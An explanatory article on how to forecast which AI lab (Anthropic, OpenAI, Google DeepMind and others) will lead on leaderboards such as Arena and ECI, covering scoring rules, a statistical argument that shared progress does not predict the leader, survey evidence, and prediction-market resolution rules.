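# Forecasting which AI lab will lead, and why it is harder than forecasting AI progress

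## What it means for an AI lab to lead, and how forecasts are made and scored

Forecasting which AI lab will lead means estimating each lab's probability of holding first place on some measure of capability at a future date. Labs, also called frontier developers, are companies that build highly capable AI models. The frontier is the best score any developer has reached on a measure at a given time, and the lead is first place on that measure at that time. A forecaster has to name both the measure and the date, because in late November 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each held first place on some published measure.

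### The competing labs

Anthropic makes the Claude models, and the strongest one available to the public is Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, makes the Gemini 4 family, whose versions are named after chemical elements (Carbon, Argon, Neon, Hydrogen). Rankings often list one model several times, with tags such as "High" or "Max" for how much computation it uses on an answer.

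A forecaster needs to consider Google as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the frontier "a two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI, but in the same week Google held the top three places on the text ranking of Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Anthropic and OpenAI had level test scores and similar revenues, with Anthropic's running at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's heading for about $70 billion.

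Meta, with its Muse models, stood fourth on that ranking. xAI, the maker of Grok, ranks lower and now appears in Arena's tables as SpaceXAI. The main Chinese competitors are Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM), with Tencent and Xiaomi behind them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Leading AI companies* that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

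Even so, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top of Arena's ranking for front-end web development in July 2026, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena results from the Chinese technology site IT之家. By the last week of November, it had fallen to 23rd in the same ranking, according to IT之家. A forecaster who gave the Chinese labs no chance of leading on any measure would have been wrong within the past six months.

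### Benchmarks, combined indexes and votes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. GDPx is a recent example. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes how 14 specialist data firms helped write 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering.

A combined index merges several benchmarks into one number. One example is the Intelligence Index, published by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. The version launched in October uses nine benchmarks and splits the weight equally among knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, carries 15% of the total, so ten extra points on it add about 1.5 points to the index. The weights are a judgment about which skills matter, and when two labs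 are a point or two apart, different but reasonable weights could reverse their order.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical fit to place models on a single scale, even when they have not all taken the same tests. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch set GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, at 150 for convenience.

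Vote-based leaderboards score models without an answer key. On Arena, a user sees two anonymous answers to the same request and picks the better one, and the site turns many such votes into scores. It has separate rankings for text, front-end development and agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. IT之家 cautions in its weekly digest that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and that readers should treat gaps within the margin of error as ties.

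### Who led in late November 2026

Arena's figures for 23 to 29 November come from IT之家. The rest come from Parekh and two pages by the index's publisher, Artificial Analysis: *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Measure | First place | Best model from another lab | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Google: Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 ±10 | Meta: Muse Wonder, 1512 ±6 | IT之家 |
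| Arena, front-end development | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, 1822 ±15 | Google: Gemini 4 Carbon, 1769 ±15 | IT之家 |
| Arena, agents | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, 27.4% ±3 | Google: Gemini 4 Neon, 18.3% | IT之家 |
| Intelligence Index | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, about 62 | Artificial Analysis |
| ECI | Anthropic and OpenAI, tied at about 174 | – | Parekh |
| AA-3D (building interactive 3D scenes) | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, 1318 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, 1271 | Artificial Analysis |
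| AA-Robotics | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, 79 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, 75 | Artificial Analysis |

OpenAI's position varies most. It ties for first on ECI and comes second on the Intelligence Index, but none of its models is in the top ten of Arena's text ranking. There was a similar gap earlier in November, when Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, found the previous GPT-6 Astra third on the Intelligence Index and 36th in Arena's votes. OpenAI's models have lately done better on tests, which are scored on correct answers, than in votes, which depend on which answers people like.

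The leader can also differ from one skill to another within a single index. GPT-6 Astra topped ECI with 166. Lee's breakdown of that score by field, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave the model a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a similar weakness. Kan and colleagues ranked it first on GDPx overall but judged it bad at software engineering, and Artificial Analysis measured no gain over GPT-6 Astra on its index of coding agents. Three evaluators using different tasks found much the same weakness, so it is probably real and not a quirk of one test.

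Some of these leads are also more secure than others. On Arena's agent ranking, Anthropic's margin over the nearest rival lab is about three times the stated error. On the text ranking, the error ranges of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Meta's Muse Wonder just touch. Google's lead there is a little safer than that suggests, because its Gemini 4 Argon, second with 1520, also ranks above Muse Wonder, and a lab needs only one model in first place.

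A snapshot like this goes out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index on 27 October. Souissi found Gemini 4 Carbon first on the same index on 8 November, and by 17 November Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2.

A model can rank first and still not be good enough for a given job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Public rankings also cover only models that outsiders can test, so the lab with the best public model may not have the best model. OpenAI has published a chart of an internal measure of how well its models predict the next word of a text, on which lower is better. Parekh reads the chart as showing about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and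 about 0.73 for a model that OpenAI has not released.

### Timeline forecasts and ranking forecasts

A timeline forecast predicts when the frontier will reach some level, or how high it will be at some date, regardless of which lab gets it there. A ranking forecast gives each lab a probability of holding first place, or another stated place, on a given measure at a given date.

To use invented numbers, a timeline forecast might give a 60% chance that the best public model will score at least 185 on ECI on 30 June 2027. A ranking forecast for the same day might give Anthropic a 40% chance of having the top model, OpenAI 35%, Google DeepMind 20%, and any other lab 5%. Both forecasts are checked against the same list of scores, the first by the highest score and the second by which lab's model achieved it. If a Google DeepMind model leads with 187, the event in the timeline forecast has happened,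 and the ranking forecast had given the actual winner a 20% chance.

A lab can lose its sole lead even when the frontier of AI capability barely moves, as happened in November 2026. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174, higher than an earlier trend would have predicted. That result mattered to anyone with a timeline forecast. Two weeks later, OpenAI's best model had drawn level at about 174. Timeline forecasters had little reason to revise because the frontier had hardly moved, but Anthropic no longer held first place alone.

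The tie also shows why a ranking question needs a resolution rule, a written rule that decides which answer was right. Without one, two people could look at the same scores and disagree about whether Anthropic led. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and settling it.

### Probabilities, market prices and the Brier score

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% probability expects such events to happen about seven times in ten. A single outcome can't show that the forecast was wrong, since things with a 30% chance happen often, but a long record can. A forecaster has good calibration if the events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities.

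Prediction markets produce probabilities through trading. Suppose a contract pays $1 if Google holds first place on Arena's text ranking on a set date, and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 70 cents, people read the price as a probability of about 70%. A trader who thinks the chance is 80% expects an average payout of 80 cents from each 70-cent contract, and so has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% has a reason to sell, which pushes the price down, and the price settles where buying and selling balance.

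A market price only approximates a probability. Fees reduce small profits, traders' money stays locked up until the question settles, and in a market with few participants one person can move the price. When a market offers a separate contract for each lab, the prices may also add up to more than a dollar even though only one lab can win. The usual correction is to divide each price by the total. If Google trades at 72 cents, Anthropic at 20 and all the others together at 12, the total is $1.04, and Google's share is 72/104, or about 69%.

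To compare forecasters, or to compare a forecaster with a market, someone has to grade the probabilities. The most common tool is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes/no question it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a higher average is worse than having no opinion. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. A 95% forecast scores 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.9025 if it does not.

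The score also rewards honesty. Suppose a lab has a 70% chance of leading. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as a forecaster who gives 50% to everything. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is the uncertainty in the event itself, which the forecaster can't control. The second term is zero only when the stated probability equals the true one.

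### Who uses ranking forecasts

Companies that buy AI services face the question most often. A wrong choice can mean spending millions of dollars on a model that is out of date by the end of the quarter, according to Axios' April 2026 article *AI's endless game of thrones*. An individual may lose hours learning a tool that soon becomes obsolete. Several business leaders told Axios that their IT teams now avoid long commitments to one model so that they can switch, and executives at several Wall Street banks said they were focusing on offering staff more than one model. This is sensible when no lab is a strong favourite to lead. A buyer with good reason to give one lab a 90% chance of leading for the next year could sign a longer contract.

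Investors have larger sums at stake. OpenAI's last private funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, and the stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion in late November, by Parekh's figures. But an investor who correctly forecast the leader on ECI could still have lost money on the shares, because first place on a benchmark is only one input to a company's value and revenue is hard to predict, even for the labs themselves. Axios reported in April that Anthropic had reached its revenue target for the end of 2026 eight months early, while OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and users.

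Governments buy AI too, and they have the same problem as other buyers. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the greater worry would be a single dominant lab, partly because government customers need to compare labs on price and compliance with their rules. Governments and safety planners, who prepare for accidents and misuse involving advanced AI, also have to decide whose models to examine first. If a dangerous ability appears first at one company, that company's security and safeguards have to work. A wrong forecast puts testers, agreements and emergency plans at one lab when the ability appears at another. Planners also need forecasts that cover unreleased models, and public leaderboards are little help with those.

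## Why a forecast of AI progress does not say who will be ahead

Buyers, investors and safety planners need to know which lab will lead, but most published forecasts about AI give a score or a date. Even if AI is far better in a year, a different company may be in front by then. A short piece of algebra shows why a predicted score does not identify the leader.

### A shared trend and each lab's own deviation

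Take any index of capability and split the score of each lab's best model into two parts:

score of lab i = T + dᵢ

T is the level common to all the labs. It rises when computing gets cheaper, investors put money into the whole industry, or a good idea spreads from one lab to the others. The deviation dᵢ is how many points lab i is above or below T on the day.

Since T is the same for every lab, it follows that:

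frontier = T + the largest dᵢ

leader = the lab with the largest dᵢ

T appears in the first line and cancels out of the second. If T rises by ten points, the frontier and every lab rise by ten, and the labs stay in the same order. Most work on forecasting AI progress is about T: how much computing power there will be, how fast training methods will improve, and whether data will run out. Even perfect answers to these questions would not determine the ranking, unless T and the deviations are connected.

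People usually draw the line on charts of AI progress through the record-setting models. That line is not quite T, because it already includes the largest deviation from T. It can look smooth even while the lead keeps changing between labs.

This alone does not make rankings hard to forecast. The difficulty depends on how far apart the labs' scores are compared with how much each score can jump before the settlement date. If one lab led by 20 points, naming next month's leader would be easy even for someone who knew nothing about T.

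### An exact case

The answer can be calculated exactly if each lab's deviation on the settlement date is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Statisticians use this distribution for maximums, such as the highest flood of the year, and it suits this problem fairly well because a lab's standing depends on the best of its models. The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent and that all labs have the same spread b, while each lab i has its own most likely deviation mᵢ. The chance that lab i's deviation is below x is then exp(−e^(−(x − mᵢ)/b)).

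Multiplying these chances together gives the chance that every lab is below x, which is the distribution of the top deviation:

exp(−Z · e^(−x/b)), where Z is the sum of e^(mⱼ/b) over all the labs

This is another Gumbel distribution with the same spread b. To find the chance that lab i leads with a deviation below x, take the probability density of lab i at each point u, multiply it by the chance that every rival is below u, and add up the results for all u below x. The sum is:

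(e^(mᵢ/b) / Z) × exp(−Z · e^(−x/b))

The left-hand factor is lab i's chance of leading, and the right-hand factor is the distribution of the top deviation. Because the joint probability is the product of these two factors, the top score and the identity of the leader are statistically independent. If someone already knows T, learning the exact top score doesn't change the probability they should assign to each lab being the leader.

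Here is an example with invented labs and b = 2:

| Lab | Most likely deviation (m) | e^(m/b) | Chance of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 34% |
| B | 0 | 1.00 | 34% |
| C | −1 | 0.61 | 20% |
| D | −2 | 0.37 | 12% |

The standard deviation of a Gumbel distribution is πb/√6, so the top score has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If the index rises 14 points a year, ECI's recent pace, one standard deviation equals about 2.2 months of progress. A forecaster who knows T can therefore predict the frontier with a typical error of about two months but will still name the wrong leader about two times in three.

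The two forecasts also depend on different news. If lab A's next model is two points better than people expected, A's chance of leading rises from 34% to 58%, but the expected top score rises by only 0.9 points, which is less than a month of progress. If instead every lab finds a cheaper way to train and the index rises by 16 points a year, the top score after a year is two points higher than it would have been, but each lab's chance of leading is unchanged.

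Comparing "two months" with "two times in three" is a little unfair to the ranking forecast, because only a timeline forecast can be nearly right. A company that buys from the second-best lab loses little if that lab trails by one point, so the difficulty of predicting the leader may not matter much to it. It matters more to a government with only one team of testers.

### Other distributions and unequal labs

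T cancels for any distribution, but the independence of the top score and the leader is special to the Gumbel case with equal spreads, so it matters how far that independence can fail in other cases.

The shape of the distribution has little effect on each lab's chance of leading. With only labs A and D, and A two points ahead, the Gumbel formula gives A a 73% chance, and normal distributions with the same standard deviation give 71%. The shape matters more once the top score is known. The tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly, so a very high top score makes it more likely that the favourite achieved it. If the tails are heavier than the Gumbel's, a very high top score moves the odds back towards even, because a head start of a point or two makes little difference to the chance of scoring that high.

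When labs' deviations have unequal spreads, the size of the top deviation can be strong evidence of who leads. Suppose a steady lab's deviation averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an erratic lab's averages −1 with a standard deviation of 3, both normally distributed. The erratic lab leads 38% of the time. But if the top deviation is above 3, the erratic lab leads with about 99% probability, because the steady lab almost never gets that high. In practice, nobody observes T separately, and a high frontier may only mean that T was high, so it is weaker evidence that the erratic lab leads.

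In late 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Its o1 model scored 142.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that December, while the best model from any other lab, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. At the pace the index has risen since, that gap equals about six months of progress. A forecaster who had foreseen both the jump and its cause would have had a good reason to name OpenAI as the leader. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 on 31 March 2025, three and a half months later. By then DeepSeek and Anthropic also had reasoning models, and the gain from reasoning had become part of the overall trend.

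### How well forecasters predict the frontier

One premise of the argument so far is that a forecaster can know T reasonably well, and the best evidence for it comes from ECI. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of thirteen reasoning models that set a record on the index when they came out, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year and accounts for about 98% of the variation in the scores. GPT-5 Pro is the furthest from the line, at 2.2 points below it, which is less than two months of progress. Part of this close fit is automatic, because records can only go up and a straight line usually fits rising numbers well.

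On 1 September 2026, the same data made it much safer to say that the frontier was near 162 than to say which company had reached it. Claude Fable 5 stood first with 162.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7. That gap is about three weeks of progress, and Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 alone ran from 159.3 to 165.8. Some of the uncertainty is probably common to both models, so their order is less doubtful than the ranges suggest, but still uncertain.

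The line has fit past data better than it has predicted new records. Extending it to early November 2026 gave about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174 for a new record-setter. Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 was at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. Forecasts of this kind are much less accurate when the slope changes. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only about 6 points a year, and extending that trend to June 2026 gives about 144, some 18 points below the actual record.

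METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. METR calls this the model's time horizon, which is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put its latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated 196 days (about 6.4 months) for the whole period since 2019, and about 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023. The trend is regular enough to extend, but it has been getting steeper.

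In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes losing confidence in a forecast after one model release. In mid-January, when the best model managed tasks of about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then managed about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. As far as results on different tasks can be compared, the original forecast now looks fairly good, and Cotra seems to have overreacted in March.

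The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. An estimate that uncertain can still be one point on a trend, but it is nearly useless for ranking two models that come out in the same month. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A large systematic error in those human times could raise or lower the models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but it would shift the models together and so distort the absolute figures more than the ranking. Comparisons between neighbouring models are uncertain mainly because the range around each estimate is wide. The reanalysis did not test whether METR's harder tasks went to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time.

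The 2025 AI Digest survey is a better test of forecasting, since people had to commit themselves in advance. AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly recruited through X and its own newsletter. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Five of the eleven questions concerned benchmarks, four concerned OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were, and the other two covered revenue and public opinion. Epoch AI published the results:

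| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
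| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with Cybench the one clear failure. The respondents also judged their own uncertainty fairly well, as between 70% and 87% of their 80% ranges contained the outcome, depending on the benchmark. They were somewhat lucky that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were typically about 30% below the final result, while later ones were about 10% above it.

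Forecasters could predict the top RE-Bench score without predicting which lab would achieve it. At the end of 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record with 0.61. A year later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro held it with 1.13, almost exactly the median forecast of 1.1. Google's lead was uncertain, because testers had not run Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and Epoch AI thinks either might have scored higher. One more test could have put a different lab first while leaving the score forecast only slightly too low.

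But none of the eleven questions was about which lab would hold a record. The survey therefore shows only that respondents could forecast scores without forecasting rankings. It can't show that they would have done worse at rankings.

Adding the labs together does not make every quantity predictable. The revenue question covered three companies combined, and the median forecast was still only about half the outcome. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error, but Epoch estimates that the true total grew about 4.8-fold in the year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple. Forecasters did better on benchmarks, where they had a longer and cleaner series of past data to extend.

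### From next week to the next few decades

Forecasting the leader a few days ahead is easy because the current scores are public and seldom change much unless somebody releases a model. In the Gumbel example, this corresponds to a very small b. A lab two points ahead of its only rival is almost certain to stay ahead if b is 0.2, but if b has grown to 2 by the settlement date, the rival has a 27% chance of overtaking it.

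Forecasts of AI progress over decades are themselves unreliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews predictions of when AI systems will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central dates in the 2030s, while some leaders of AI labs expected it within one to four years. In a large survey of experts, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Differing definitions account for some of the spread, but Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different dates.

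Accurate benchmark forecasts a year ahead have not settled that dispute. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. The post also says that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest AI is on track for 2030, but that is weak support because the two groups were about equally accurate.

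Errors in forecasting the frontier keep growing with the horizon. If the predicted rate of progress is wrong by 2 points a year, the forecast is off by 2 points after one year and 20 after ten. But uncertainty about the leader stops growing once the labs seem equally likely to lead. With four labs, that means a 25% chance each, or slightly less to allow for companies that do not yet exist. So the claim that rankings are harder to forecast than progress applies mainly to horizons from a few months to a few years.

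Even in that range, the answer depends on the measure. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records on Epoch's ECI line, and until June 2026 a forecaster who always named OpenAI would have done fairly well on that index.

### Whether a lead can feed on itself

The main objection is that T and the deviations may not stay separate. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, the lab with the best model also has the best automated researchers, so it improves faster than its rivals and its lead grows. A timeline forecast would then be relevant to the ranking, because leads would start to grow when AI became able to do the research.

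As an invented example of how strong this feedback could be, suppose each extra index point adds 0.7 points a year to a lab's own rate of progress. A two-point gap would then grow to about four points after one year and eight after two. With b fixed at 2 and only one rival, the leader's chance of staying ahead would rise from 73% to 88% after one year and 98% after two. Without the feedback, it would stay at 73%.

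The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It predicted that by late 2025 the leading lab would be using its models to speed up its own research, and that the other labs would be three to nine months behind. At 14 ECI points a year, that is a lead of 3.5 to 10.5 points, which in the two-lab example gives the front-runner at least an 85% chance of being ahead. If the scenario had been right, it would by now be fairly easy to forecast how the labs will rank.

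The labs stayed close together instead. *AI in 2025* (2025), a long review essay published at the end of that year, noted that OpenAI, which had led earlier, and several other labs were clustering around the same level. It treats this as weak evidence that AI-driven research was not yet producing gains, but allows that it might in 2026. The AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), concedes the point and puts the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. In the two-lab example, a lead of that size gives the front-runner a 50% to 76% chance.

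This is stronger evidence against the scenario's schedule than against its mechanism. By AI Futures Project's own grading, measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and AI's boost to research was also behind schedule. If AI was not yet speeding up research very much, it could not have done much to widen a lab's lead.

That excuse has since become weaker. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central finding was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz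 estimates that this is several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule.

Even so, a doubling at one company does not by itself mean that a lead is widening. If OpenAI has sped up by as much, the increase belongs in T and cancels out like any other shared gain. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on ECI in late November, which is consistent with this. But Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its unreleased models are included, so a gap could be opening that no public ranking shows.

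Anthropic seems to think secrets matter. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Keeping such knowledge secret helps a lab keep its lead, but ideas can still spread to other labs, as they did after o1.

The strength of the feedback is also somewhat uncertain. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks it into three steps: a better model supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort yields a better model. Davidson finds the evidence for the first step much stronger than before. But more labour may not help for long if researchers, human or AI, are waiting for computing power to run their experiments. Davidson judges that a doubling without an obvious shortage rules out the most pessimistic versions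 of that view, but not a later shortage. If a shortage does occur, the lab with the most computing power will have the advantage, and it may not be the lab with the best model.

A forecaster who takes compounding seriously should therefore let their timeline affect how concentrated their probabilities are across labs. Someone who expects AI to take over most research in 2027 has more reason than someone who expects it in 2040 to think that whichever lab pulls ahead will hold its lead in 2028. But the timeline doesn't indicate which lab that will be. AI 2027 calls its leading company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. The same team later estimated a lead of zero to two months without naming the company that held it, as a reader complained in the comments.

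## Choosing the measure and writing the question

Because the leading labs are so close together, anyone forecasting which will be first on Arena or ECI should know how each measure turns raw results into a ranking. The two apply similar mathematics to quite different data.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

The obvious way to rank models from votes is by the share of contests each one wins, but a model that had mostly met weak opponents would then look too good. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each model has a score, and the chance that model A (score a) beats model B (score b) depends only on the gap:

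P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400))

A model has a 50% chance of winning a vote against a model with the same score, a 64% chance if it leads by 100 points, and a 91% chance if it leads by 400. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

Two models that have never been compared directly can still be compared through the opponents they share. If A beats C in 60% of votes, its odds against C are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If B beats C in 55%, its odds are 1.22. Dividing 1.5 by 1.22 gives A odds of 1.23 against B, or a 55% chance of winning. Real preferences don't always fit this calculation, and voters may prefer B to A even though A does better against C. The scores are then a compromise between conflicting results, and they depend on which models were compared and how often.

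A change in weighting can move a leaderboard's scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began giving less weight to pairings that occur often in July 2025, to balance models with many votes against models with few. This widened the error ranges, and Arena warned that more models would tie in rank as a result.

Users tend to prefer longer and more neatly formatted answers. Arena can adjust for this with "style control", which adds terms to the formula for features such as length, headings and lists. Suppose two models give equally good content, but one writes more and wins 54% of the votes for that reason alone. It leads by 28 points without style control, but the two are level when style control is applied. Both figures are valid, but only the first includes the effect of style on users' votes.

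In May 2026, Arena used the same technique on a new source of votes. Since March it had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if another model from the same company, or the model itself, had written the earlier replies in the chat. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias before it counted the votes.

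### How ECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind ECI. Their formula matches a model against a benchmark instead of against another model. A model with capability C should get this score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α measures how sharply scores rise with capability, and is low when a benchmark mixes easy tasks with very hard ones.

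Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A benchmark gets a high difficulty if strong models do badly on it, and a model gets a high capability if it does well on hard benchmarks. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would fit the data equally well, so Epoch AI fixes the scale with two reference models, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and sets the latter at 130. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, so a new release may not have a score when a question settles.

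On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 162 would score 35.4% and a model at 161 would score 31.0%, a difference that a large enough test could detect. If the difficulty were 140, they would score 98.8% and 98.5%, and a few mistakes in the answer key could reverse their order. The order at the top of ECI therefore depends mainly on the few benchmarks that are still hard for the best models.

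Reducing each model to one number also hides what the labs are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google more for images. If they are right, adding another coding benchmark to ECI would tend to raise Anthropic's score relative to Google's even if neither lab's models had improved.

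Epoch AI leaves out vote-based scores like Arena's because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Some of its data comes from the labs, which can choose what to publish, so Epoch also runs its own tests and uses results from independent leaderboards.

### The clauses of a resolution rule

Polymarket and Kalshi, two large prediction markets, have offered contracts on which company will have the best model. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August* reproduces Polymarket's rules for August 2025, and Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* gives those for December 2026. *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, describes a Kalshi contract based on LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't rely on memorised answers.

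| Contract | Measure | What decides the winner | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, August 2025 | Arena text ranking, style control off | Highest score, then alphabetical order of companies | Noon Eastern time, 31 August 2025 |
| Polymarket, December 2026 | Arena text ranking, style control off | Best rank, then unrounded score, then alphabetical order | Noon Eastern time, 31 December 2026 |
| Kalshi, December 2026 | LiveBench coding average | First place | 10 a.m. Eastern time, 31 December 2026 |

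The titles of both Polymarket contracts mention only the "best AI model", but the rules specify one Arena ranking. In the last week of November 2026, Google led that ranking while Anthropic led the one for front-end development. The rules also use scores without style control, which Arena normally applies to the text ranking, so a trader who follows the scores on Arena's main page may be using the wrong ones.

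Changing the measure from score to rank does not change which model wins, as long as score breaks ties in rank. Models can share a rank when their error ranges overlap, but the model with the highest score always has the best rank, even if others share it.

Using the unrounded score makes more difference. Suppose two labs are evenly matched and the gap between their scores on the settlement date has a standard deviation of 10 points. They then have about a 4% chance of showing the same whole number. If the rule uses the displayed scores and breaks ties alphabetically, the lab listed first wins all of those ties instead of half. That raises Anthropic's chance of beating Google, or Google's of beating xAI, by two percentage points, which traders can easily miss.

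A question about ECI also needs a tie-break, because there was a tie in late November. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. A question writer can do the same with unrounded scores, or require a minimum margin and add "no clear leader" as a possible answer.

All three contracts resolve on which lab is first at one moment. A question about whether a lab will be first *at any time before* a date is at least as likely to resolve yes. If a lab has a 10% chance of leading at the end of each month, and the months are independent, it has a 72% chance of leading at least once in twelve months. The true figure is lower because a leader often stays ahead for more than a month, but it could still be several times 10%.

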